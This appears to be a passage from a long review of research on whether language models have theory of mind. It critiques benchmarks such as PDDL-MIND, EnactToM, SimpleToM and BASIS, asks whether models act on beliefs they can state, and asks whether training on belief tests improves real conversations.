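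About half the questions had the same answer for every character, so tracking the facts was enough to answer them. Surprisingly, the models did worse on these questions. GPT-4o got 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters differed, and Llama and Mixtral showed the same pattern. *Explore Theory of Mind* concludes that models are bad at tracking the state of the world, which they must do before they can track anyone's beliefs about it.

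Another possible explanation is that models have learned to expect false beliefs, as GPT-4 seemed to with Ullman's stories. Some of the easier questions ask what a character thinks, as in "Where does Beth think Anne is?", when everyone in the story knows the answer. A model that expects false beliefs would get these questions wrong even if it had tracked every event.

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) found the opposite pattern. Their program StorySim generates new stories and pairs questions about minds with comparable questions about the state of the world. Most models did better on the questions about the world, so poor tracking of the world can't explain all of their errors about minds. The comparison is easier to interpret because the stories were not selected for a model's past mistakes.

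### Doing the tracking for the model

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the question. They removed the work of tracking from the task and measured how much better the models did. Their method, PDDL-MIND, uses the Planning Domain Definition Language to describe what must be true before each action can happen and what changes afterwards. For example, a person must be in the kitchen to open a fridge there, and afterwards they have seen what is inside.

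Suppose a story describes the contents of a flat and says that Karen opens and closes the fridge, then the microwave. PDDL-MIND handles it in four steps:

1. A language model lists the people and objects and where they are at the start.
2. The language model translates the story into actions from a fixed list, such as "open the fridge".
3. An ordinary program checks whether each action is possible. If it is, the program updates the state of the flat and the list of things that Karen has seen or heard. If it isn't, the program ignores the action.
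4. The language model reads the resulting record and answers the question.

Yi and colleagues tested this on the benchmarks MMToM-QA, MuMa-ToM and FANToM. MMToM-QA has questions about the beliefs and goals of one person moving around a home, and MuMa-ToM adds other people and conversation. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with different amounts of help.

| Help given to GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
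|---|---|---|---|
| None, but it reasons in writing | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| List of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| List of actions and checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain came from translating the story into a list of actions. Checking that list with a program added another 9 to 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o without help and gained less from the full method, rising from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA and from 58.6% to 88.6% on MuMa-ToM.

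The figures for FANToM are less comparable. Yi and colleagues describe the human score of 87.5% as an average over individual questions, but in Kim and colleagues' results it is the share of question sets that people answered entirely correctly. GPT-4o's 80.0% is an average over individual questions, so people are further ahead than they appear in the table.

Yi and colleagues infer that these benchmarks mainly test parsing (turning the text into events) and keeping track of what the events change. They also examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors on the first two benchmarks. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 the record was right but the reasoning failed. Since GPT-4o got about 12% of the questions wrong overall, they estimate that only about 8% of the questions exposed a failure to reason about minds.

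One of those failures was on a story in which Karen saw a bag of chips in the microwave and left it there. Asked whether she was looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o noted that she had left the chips behind, which suggests that she wanted something else, but still answered "chips".

The inference has two difficulties. First, the record lists what each person has seen and heard, as well as describing the flat. For a FANToM question about who knows the breed of Linda's dog, a list of who heard Linda say it is nearly the answer. Critics of the benchmarks can argue that a simple program produced the list, so the questions never required any understanding of minds. Defenders can reply that working out who knows what is a central part of theory of mind, and that PDDL-MIND did it for the model.

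The choice between these descriptions matters because this step seems to be the hardest for models. When Bawatneh and colleagues gave models a list of correct beliefs to label, the models correctly identified who had access to the information only 56% to 75% of the time. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still attributed knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent.

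Second, the help didn't improve all kinds of question equally. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o got 85.3% of the belief questions right without help and 91.0% with the record, while its score on questions about goals rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief score hardly changed. So the models' main difficulty on this benchmark had been working out what people wanted. On MuMa-ToM, by contrast, GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

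Yi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from how well their list of actions fits these benchmarks. Test designers can still use their method to check whether a model's errors come from misreading the story. If the model gets a question wrong even with an accurate record of events, misreading is an unlikely cause. SpatialToM's written record served a similar purpose for newer models, and GPT-6 Astra still got most of its questions about changing beliefs wrong.

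### The defenders' reply

Defenders of fixed tests can point out that people make mistakes on them too. Ullman reports no human scores, so we don't know how many readers would overlook the clear plastic. On MMToM-QA, people scored 82.5%, lower than GPT-4o's score with a checked record. If a few careless errors don't show that people lack theory of mind, they shouldn't be enough to show that a model lacks it.

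This reply works better for some tests than for others. People agreed with ExploreToM's answers 99% of the time for the bare stories but 89% after a language model rewrote them in more natural prose, probably because the rewriting made some ambiguous. People therefore seem to have little trouble with the plain versions, on which models scored so poorly. GPT-4 also failed consistently on transparent containers, whereas a careless reader would be right some of the time.

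Defenders have stronger evidence for their claim that newer models have overcome many of the old failures. Several older benchmarks are nearly solved. According to Yi and colleagues, models that reason in writing do so well on ToMi and BigToM that few errors remain to study. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before they answer handle modified stories better. Some consider a character's point of view without being told to.

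Those models also sometimes write that a story is a classic false-belief test, which suggests that they recognise the plot. The paper argues that recognition can't be the whole explanation because the models also improved on other kinds of task. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest form of pattern matching, but Ullman's alterations have been public since February 2023, so a newer model may have learned them too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about GPT-4, whose training data probably included the older tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included items from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that was the source of one of the six Shapira and colleagues used.

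### What a better story can repair

Test designers can fix many of these defects without making the test interactive. Kosinski, for example, added true-belief stories, which removed the bias towards false beliefs. GPT-4 still solved most of his tasks, so it can't have succeeded just by always giving the outdated answer. Designers can also generate new stories to reduce memorisation, ask several questions about the same belief, and provide a record of events to check whether the model misread the text.

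Keeping such a test secure is harder. Ullman didn't publish a program for generating more alterations, because developers could train a model on its output until it passed. The model would then have seen so many variations that passing would be weak evidence of how it reasons. He acknowledged that his paper probably made testing harder for future researchers in the same way. A private set of stories avoids this problem for a while, but other researchers can't check it.

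Even a secret and perfectly balanced test records only answers, and different processes can produce the same answers. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) therefore examines the internal workings of two models, mainly a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It identifies a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to false beliefs, but also to out-of-date photographs and to problems that don't involve ordinary language.

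This is evidence against the idea that the models only recognise the Sally-Anne plot, since the other problems have very different content. It also shows that the models can do much of what a correct answer requires without any process specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models use an additional process for beliefs. Researchers could check this with a fixed test that includes cases where a belief would change but a photograph would not. For example, if Anne phones Sally to say that the marble is now in the box, Sally will update her belief, but a photograph of the marble in the basket will still be out of date.

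## Does a model that can state a partner's belief act on it?

A model might correctly say what Sally believes when asked, yet fail to warn her when she goes to the wrong place. We usually assume that a person who can tell us what Sally thinks will also take it into account when deciding what to do. Riemer and colleagues, in a paper presented at ICML 2025, argue that we should not assume this about language models. Models often give convincing explanations of their choices that have little to do with how they made those choices, and a correct statement about a partner may have just as little to do with what the model does next.

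### Scoring the prediction and the play

Riemer and colleagues define one score for predicting a partner and another for playing well with that partner. Suppose the partner makes the moves a₁, …, a_T and the model predicts â₁, …, â_T. Then

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)).

The function φ determines what the tester compares. It may leave the moves as they are or convert them into something more abstract, such as the goal or belief behind them. D is any measure of the distance between the two results. In the experiments described here, φ leaves the moves as they are and D is the percentage of moves the model predicted wrongly.

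The functional score is a regret. If the model earns rₜ in round t, and the best possible play against the same partner would have earned rₜ*, then

functional regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T).

The model's predictions don't appear in this formula, so a model can do well on one score and badly on the other. To connect the two scores, Riemer and colleagues imagine a player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the model loses much more than this player would, it could have done better by acting on predictions it was able to make.

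Some games can't reveal a lack of functional theory of mind, because the same play is good against every partner. To check for this, Riemer and colleagues suggest taking the best play against one partner, using it against a partner drawn at random, and measuring its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best reply to that partner. Paper, for example, is the best reply to rock, but it falls one point short of the best reply against paper and two points short against scissors. Its average regret is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 point a round, so rock-paper-scissors passes the check easily.

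### An opponent who always plays rock

In the simplest experiment, each model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always made the same throw. If the partner always throws rock, a player who throws at random wins, draws and loses equally often, so its average score is zero. Throwing paper every time would earn 1 point a round, so the random player's regret, the gap between the two scores, is 1 point a round.

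Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly predicted 96.8% of its partners' throws in rock, paper, scissors, but its own play was hardly better than random. Its regret, the average number of points by which it fell short of the best throw, was 0.971 a round. Playing the best response to each prediction would have reduced this to 0.048, the figure that Riemer and colleagues report. That figure follows if the two possible errors are equally common. Against rock, wrongly predicting scissors leads to throwing rock, which draws and scores one point less than winning. Wrongly predicting paper leads to throwing scissors, which loses and scores two points less. The average shortfall is 1.5 points per error, so the regret is 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 a round.

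The table also includes a simple learning program, which tries each throw, records what it earned and then mostly repeats the best one.

| Player | Throws predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
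| Mistral Large 2, given its own prediction | 94.6% | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The older models could have made their accurate predictions without representing another player. Riemer and colleagues described each past round in a sentence of the same form, then had the model complete the next sentence with the partner's throw. This partner always makes the same throw, so the right word is the one that filled the same gap in every earlier sentence. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral to predict the throw by answering a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When it also reasoned in writing first, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. The experiment therefore shows that we can't infer good play from a high prediction score, but it is weaker evidence that the models understood their partner and then ignored that understanding.

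Random throws can be defended because they are the equilibrium of the game, so no opponent can exploit them. Riemer and colleagues accept that this is the right policy among perfectly rational players, but they argue that language models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, and that a player who prepares for the worst gives up whatever it could gain by adapting. Random play is hard to justify against an opponent that has played only rock for fifty rounds.

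They also concede that further training with rewards would easily fix a model's play in games this small. But companies don't usually retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt using the conversation history.

### Telling the model what comes next

A model could lose because it doesn't use its prediction when choosing a move, or because it can't work out the best reply to the move it predicts. Riemer and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 70B by telling it the partner's next move. A competent player who knows that move and the payoffs has no regret. In rock-paper-scissors, the model's regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238 a round, and to 0.153 when the researchers also told it to maximise its points. That is still nearly twice the regret of the simple learning program, which was given neither the payoffs nor the partner's next move.

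Riemer and colleagues ran the same test with the prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other nothing. Against a partner whose choice never changes, defecting always pays more. Llama-3 had the partner's choice and instructions to maximise its points, yet it earned 0.767 fewer points a round than it would have by always defecting. Removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced this shortfall to 0.241, although a player needs the payoffs to know which choice is better and should have done worse without them. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt.

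This amounts to a full-information condition, which I think changes what the experiment shows. Much of Llama-3's regret remained when it had nothing left to infer about its partner, so the regret came partly from failing to work out the best reply. A tester who saw only the points would have attributed that failure to its theory of mind.

DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a smaller model trained to imitate a reasoning model, had the opposite profile. Against partners who never changed their throw it played slightly better than the simple learning program, with a regret of 0.074. Yet it predicted only 63.7% of their throws, and a player who followed those predictions would have lost 0.544 a round. Somehow it did the right thing without being able to say what its partner would do. (It played with the usual names of the throws, while some of the other models chose between arbitrary letters, so small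 differences between rows of the table mean little.)

The distilled model did much worse in the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, who copies the other player's previous choice. Always cooperating with this partner earns 8 points a round, while always defecting earns 10 in the first round and 5 in each later round, or about 3 points a round less. The model predicted 88.9% of the partner's choices but still lost far more than the simple learning program. To do well, it had to account for how defecting now would make the partner defect next time, which a correct forecast of the partner's current choice doesn't show.

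In another game, where both players score only if they make the same choice, the distilled model did very well with a partner that copied its choices. In that game, the choice that scores most now also leads the partner to make the choice that scores most later. The failure in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a failure to plan ahead.

### Agents that must tell each other things

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and three small games are a narrow test. In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues tested newer models with EnactToM, the simulated household in which agents hold private information and can send only a few messages. Every task bars some agents from some rooms. More than half also restrict who may write to whom, so an agent may have to send a fact through a third agent.

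The program that writes the tasks starts with a formal goal, which can include knowledge as well as objects. If K_B(p) means that agent B knows p, a goal might be

K_A(K_B(the bowl is on the table)),

which requires A to know that B knows where the bowl is. The goals nest up to three agents deep. Only the physical part of a goal counts towards success, while the knowledge part supplies the belief questions that the agents answer afterwards.

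The benchmark has a standard half and a hard half, and Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times. On the hard half, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, though on average they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues present this as a sharp gap between reporting a belief and acting on it.

The comparison is unfair because the acting score requires success in all three runs, while the belief score requires it in only a single run. Gemini Pro completed 6.7% of tasks in a single run. At that rate, a model would complete only about 0.03% of tasks three times in a row if the runs were independent. When the belief questions also had to be answered correctly in all three runs, the models passed them on only about 16% of the hard tasks. The next table therefore uses single runs for both scores.

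| Model | Hard: acted | Hard: answered | Standard: acted | Standard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 6.7% | 63.3% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 4.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 44.2% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
| Average of all seven | 5.2% | 45.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |

There is still a large gap between answering and acting on the hard tasks. The averages are almost equal on the standard tasks, where the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering.

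The way Juneja and colleagues chose the tasks probably explains much of this difference, because they selected for failure to complete a task but not for wrong answers to the belief questions. The program that writes new tasks works from examples, and for the hard half, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. The program also kept a new task only if the target model failed when some information was private and succeeded when all of it was public. Models answered the belief questions much better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the hard tasks are hard only for acting.

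The scores also rest on fewer tasks than described. Juneja and colleagues put 150 tasks in each half, but the share of tasks that each model completed at least once is always a multiple of 2.5%, and the margins of error match a sample of 120 runs. Both patterns are consistent with 40 tasks run three times each. Three of the seven models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures.

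The belief questions also have problems. Agents must give exact names in an exact order, so some wrong answers may be formatting errors. And because the questions come at the end, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent knew in time to act. It could have learned the answer from a later message.

### What went wrong in the household

The records of individual episodes are better evidence than the headline result. Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed episodes and judged that 37 failed because agents mishandled what others knew or could do.

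In one episode, three agents had to put a picture frame on the right kitchen cabinet, and each could send one message. One agent knew from the start that the right cabinet was number 43 but couldn't enter the kitchen. It spent its early turns on other jobs. On turn 5, a second agent, who didn't know the number, guessed 40 and sent the third agent there with the frame. The first agent could have named cabinet 43 on turn 1, but it did so only on turn 16, when its teammate had no messages left and the episode was about to end.

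In another episode, an agent that could reach only one teammate tried to send the number of the right table to someone else, and the system blocked the message. The agent then used its message to the reachable teammate for something less important. In tasks with private goals, some agents announced their goals in their first message, which let the others block them. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure to foresee how partners will react. It might equally be honesty that developers deliberately trained into the model, and people who share a house with several AI agents might prefer it.

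The judgement that 37 of 40 failures had this kind of cause deserves some caution. The published summary gives counts for only three of the five types of failure, and these add up to 19. One type is a break in the chain of knowledge, as when an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammate who needed to know. But knowledge doesn't count towards success, so not telling the teammate can't have caused the failure by itself. The same agent also told the team that it still had to find a bottle.

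### Noticing that a belief matters

The agent with the cabinet number might have answered correctly if someone had asked whether its teammates knew the number. Without that question, it may never have assessed what they knew. An older experiment with fixed stories tests this explanation more directly, because the researchers could add one piece of help at a time.

In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) converted about 500 ToMi stories into choices of action, a task they called "Thinking for Doing" (T4D). In one story, Owen leaves the room, and Nathan moves a suit from the cupboard to a basket. The new version adds that both men plan to use the suit soon. The model has to say which character it would help most by giving them information, rather than where Owen will look. The answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where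 the suit is.

GPT-4 answered 93% of the original questions correctly but only 50% of the new ones, where random guessing would score 26%. People found the choice easy, and at least 17 of 20 raters agreed on each item in a sample of about 80.

Zhou and colleagues then tried three kinds of hint:

- "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard", which gives the model the belief.
- A note that the information concerns an object's location, which doesn't mention anyone's belief.
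- A statement of what the story leaves unsaid, such as that both containers are in the same room.

Giving models the belief or the note about location improved scores a great deal, while spelling out the setting helped little. Since the note doesn't state a belief, the models must have worked out the rest once they knew what to look for. This fits the view that they could infer Owen's belief but didn't notice that they needed it. But the note may also have helped just by clarifying what the information was about, which the original question didn't say, though people coped without that clarification.

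A general instruction also raised GPT-4's score, from 50% to 71%. Zhou and colleagues told it to predict what might happen to each character and then consider which action would help, without telling it what any character believed.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a similar gap in everyday situations. Their benchmark has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story never says that she can't see inside. There are three questions, each with two possible answers:

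- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Many of the 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were right more than 95% of the time about what the character knew. Those three each scored at least 30 points lower when predicting what the character would do next. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did best at predicting behaviour, with 84.1%. The third question, whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, was often the hardest. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0% on awareness, 40.6% on predicting behaviour and 22.3% on judging it.

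Random guessing would score 50% on each question, so models that score well below that are making a consistent mistake. They predict that Mary will report mould she doesn't know about, and they judge that she was wrong to buy the product. They may treat facts from the story as things Mary also knows, even though they answer correctly when asked directly whether she knows them. Or they may be following a storytelling convention, since a writer who mentions mould in the first sentence usually has someone find it. Human readers could have the same expectation, but Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three annotators accepted the intended answers. This makes the answer key reliable but excludes stories on which people would have disagreed.

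Gu and colleagues call the last two questions "applied" theory of mind. But predicting what Mary will do is still literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model only forecasts someone else's action and makes no decision of its own. *SimpleToM* therefore shows that literal theory of mind is more than one ability, and that a benchmark with only belief questions can overestimate how well a model will predict behaviour. It doesn't show that models fail to act on beliefs they can state.

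### Requests that rest on a mistake

People often ask AI assistants for the wrong thing. Someone whose program fails with a missing-module error may ask the assistant to reinstall the module. If the module is installed but the program is running in a different Python environment, reinstalling it won't fix the error. A helpful assistant has to recognize that the request comes from a false belief and fix the actual problem.

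In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 390 cases like this from existing data on software, education, culture and personal preferences. They tested six models, including some from summer and autumn 2026, in two ways. In one, the model simply helped the user, and the researchers asked it in separate prompts what the user believed and what kind of person the user was. In the other, they told the model in a single prompt to infer these things and use them in its solution. The table gives the average solution score out of 100, first with no earlier conversation and then with ten turns of it.

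| Model | Only asked to help | Told to infer the user's belief and use it | The same, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13 points from the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained about 5, though Claude's solutions for the preference cases got slightly worse. Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5.6-Sol's improvement, because it scored only 26.0 when Ruan and colleagues told it to think step by step without mentioning the user's mind. Giving models the user's true belief generally improved their solutions, but giving them a belief from a different case made the solutions worse on average.

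The noticing problem that Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 seems to persist in some form in much newer models, though three features of the test may exaggerate it.

All 390 users in Ruan and colleagues' test are mistaken, so a model that doubted every request would do well. Kosinski's early false-belief test had the same weakness. Telling the model to think about what the user believes may help partly by warning it that the user is wrong. Checking this would require adding users whose requests are fine and penalising an assistant that second-guesses them.

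The marking may also favour answers that talk about the mistake. An AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B, marks each solution against a checklist, and the instructions for writing these checklists require the model to explicitly refute the user's misconception. An assistant that fixed the Python environment without mentioning the error could score lower than one that also explained it. People who marked 300 sampled answers mostly agreed with the judge, but they used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias. The judge is also one of the six models tested.

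The conversation made a bigger difference than the instruction. Adding ten turns of it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by another 31 points. But Ruan and colleagues never tested the conversation without the instruction, so we don't know whether telling a model to consider the user's belief still helps once the model has seen the user at work, which it usually has in practice.

*BASIS* stands for "Belief-Aware Solutions in Interactive Settings", but the benchmark is static by the definitions used here. A script generated the conversations in advance, and the model reads them and gives one solution, with no reply from the user. The model can't ask which environment the user's program is running in, a question many people would ask first.

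Ruan and colleagues also tried the idea in two existing tests where several agents each have part of the information and must work together to succeed as a group. They told the agents to consider what the others might know and think when communicating and acting.

| Model | HiddenBench, usual prompt | HiddenBench, told to consider others' minds | AgentWebBench, usual prompt | AgentWebBench, told to consider others' minds |
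|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.4 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.5 | 79.2 | 41.6 | 45.9 |

These gains are smaller than GPT-5.6-Sol's but more convincing in one respect, because agents earn no checklist points for mentioning a belief. A general instruction to think carefully might have helped as much, though, since Ruan and colleagues compared the new prompt only with the usual one.

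### A hundred real coding sessions

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from an annotation study that Ruan and colleagues did before building the benchmark. Experienced programmers reviewed a sample of 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents, and judged the user's request incomplete or incorrect in 47 of them. They traced 25 of these requests to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences or assumptions. Following the request literally would not have been enough to finish the task in any of the 47 sessions.

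The agents recognised the problem and acted on it in 9 of the 47 sessions. In 22 they did what the user said. In the other 16 they asked clarifying questions that assumed the user's mistaken view of the problem. An example would be asking which version of the module to reinstall.

The study probably overstates how often requests are flawed, because Ruan and colleagues included only sessions of more than eight turns, and a flawed request may itself make a session run long. The figure of 9 in 47 is less open to this objection, although the sample would also have missed short sessions in which an agent quickly cleared up a misunderstanding. No one stopped the agents to ask what the user believed, so some may have known that the user was mistaken and others may not. A developer would need to tell these cases apart to fix the problem.

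## Does training on labelled tests improve live interaction?

If fixed tests measure the ability a good assistant needs, training a model to score higher on them should make it better at working with people. Researchers can reliably raise the scores in several ways, but have only recently begun to check whether users notice any benefit.

### Three ways to raise a score

The easiest way to improve a model's answers is to change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a general instruction to think ahead, known as Foresee and Reflect. Another method, SimToM, has the model remove from the story everything a character did not see or hear, then answer from what is left.

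*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) leaves less of the work to the model. The model helps turn the story into a step-by-step record, fixed rules update each character's beliefs only from what that character could observe, and the system rejects any answer that contradicts the record. With this help, GPT-5.4's average score on five fixed tests rose from 72.6% to 95.6%, compared with 77.7% when it was only told to organise its own reasoning around observations, beliefs and goals. Most of the gain therefore came from the external record, as it did with PDDL-MIND, and a live conversation has no finished story to turn into a record.

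*Explore Theory of Mind* used its story generator to produce 79,700 training items, each with a story, a question and the answer. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1 8B to reproduce the answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F₁) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The often quoted gain of 27 points was on ToMi, whose stories use a small subset of the events in the training stories. The model gained nothing on FANToM, possibly because FANToM's conversations can run to more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while training cut everything off at 300.

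Reinforcement learning lets a model develop its own reasoning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had small Qwen2.5 models write 16 responses to each of 3,200 questions. A response earned 1 point for the right format and 2 for the right answer, and lost the same amounts if the format or answer was wrong. If all 16 responses have the right format but only four are correct, the correct ones earn 3 points each and the others −1, so the average is (4 × 3 − 12 × 1) / 16 = 0. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The points for correctness come from an answer key, so this is still training on labelled questions, even though the reasoning has no labels.

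Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM from 40.7% to 84.5%, about as much as supervised fine-tuning, which raised it to 86.5%. Reinforcement learning left scores on school mathematics problems unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning reduced them almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned to answer without showing any working.

The smaller models also learned to score well without reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score while its responses became 88% shorter. But the 7-billion-parameter model kept writing out who knew what. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this written reasoning with the concluding sentence removed, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

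### Transfer to other fixed tests

A model that has learned to track beliefs should do better on every kind of belief question. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a similar reward on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, using 900 questions from each.

Training on FANToM's two-way belief questions raised the score on them from 27% to 91.5%. But when the same model had to list who in the same kind of conversation knew a fact or could answer a question about it, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. On OpenToM, which none of the models had trained on, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained one. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered the score on FANToM's two-way questions from 27% to 14.5%.

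The jump to 91.5% is less impressive because the untrained model scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question. It was making a consistent error, and training could have fixed much of that by reversing the model's preference between the two answers.

In both studies, models trained on Hi-ToM questions up to third order did extremely well on fourth-order questions they had never seen. Lu and colleagues interpret this as successful generalisation, but Sarangi and Salam take it as a sign that the model was exploiting a pattern, because it did better on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, which should be easier.

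They do not identify the pattern, but one is easy to construct. Suppose five people leave a room one at a time, and each moves the object just before leaving. The answer to a nested question is where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left, because they saw nothing together after that. A model could ignore the question and always answer with the object's location when the first of all five left. It would be right whenever that person is among those named, which happens one time in five for a first-order question and four times in five for a fourth-order one.

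| Order of the question | This rule | Untrained model | Trained only on fourth order | Trained on first to third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 65.8% | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| Second | 40% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Third | 60% | 29.2% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 80% | 34.2% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores slightly higher than the rule at every order. We would expect this if the model used such a rule, because some characters in the real stories leave without moving anything, which would make the rule right more often. The similar scores don't prove that the model used it. The model trained on the first three orders must have learned something more, because the rule alone would get only about a fifth of first-order questions right.

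Across the three studies, training helped most on tests that resemble the training stories. ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM all use scripted stories in which people move objects between containers. Scores on OpenToM's longer narratives rose only modestly in *Explore Theory of Mind* and hardly at all in Sarangi and Salam's study, which used far fewer training questions. Training on a larger and more varied set might therefore transfer better, at least to other stories.

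### Seven modified models in conversation

Gong and colleagues then tested such models in conversations. They applied Foresee and Reflect, SimToM-style perspective-taking, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, which left seven modified models to compare with the two originals.

All four methods were designed for stories, so Gong and colleagues adapted them. They rewrote the prompts to have the model consider what the user knows, wants and might ask next. In the training data, they replaced the main character's name with "I" and changed little else. One training story refers to the eyes of "I" as "her eyes", and its question begins "In which room does I think that Liam will search". A model trained on stories like this still learns to name a location in a story and gets no practice in replying to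 anyone.

The nine tasks fall into two groups:

- Seven have a goal that a program can check. ChatBench covers five subjects, three of them in mathematics plus physics and moral reasoning, and scores the final answer that a simulated user reaches with the model's help. The other two are writing code and editing documents with a simulated user.
- Two are about emotional support, with ratings for seven qualities such as listening, empathy and ethics.

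The table gives each model's score on a first-person version of Hi-ToM, its overall ChatBench score, and its ratings out of 10 on MentalChat16K, the first of the two support tasks.

| Model | Hi-ToM, first person | ChatBench | Support, overall | Support, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 83.18 | 7.37 | 6.24 |
| with Foresee and Reflect | 50.7% | 83.43 | 7.58 | 6.42 |
| with perspective-taking | 51.3% | 82.63 | 7.58 | 6.28 |
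| with supervised fine-tuning | 52.0% | 83.31 | 7.40 | 6.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 71.38 | 7.37 | 5.85 |
| with Foresee and Reflect | 38.8% | 70.98 | 7.39 | 5.72 |
| with perspective-taking | 37.5% | 69.85 | 7.49 | 5.80 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 38.1% | 69.62 | 7.36 | 5.58 |
| with reinforcement learning | Not reported | 70.81 | 7.38 | 5.50 |

No method significantly improved any of the goal-directed tasks. Foresee and Reflect came closest, raising GPT-4o's score on moral reasoning from 76.2 to 80.5, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Fine-tuned Llama's physics score fell significantly, by 6.6 points.

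In emotional support, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating by 0.21 points, while fine-tuning raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.03. Both kinds of training significantly lowered Llama's ethics rating, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.40 on the second support task. The gains from prompting may have little to do with inferring mental states, since the adapted Foresee and Reflect prompt also includes an instruction to "maintain a helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". But the perspective-taking prompt did equally well on MentalChat16K without such an instruction.

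### A hundred people rank the replies

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people and assigned half to each family of models. Each person chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from all versions of their model, and the top-ranked reply became part of the conversation.

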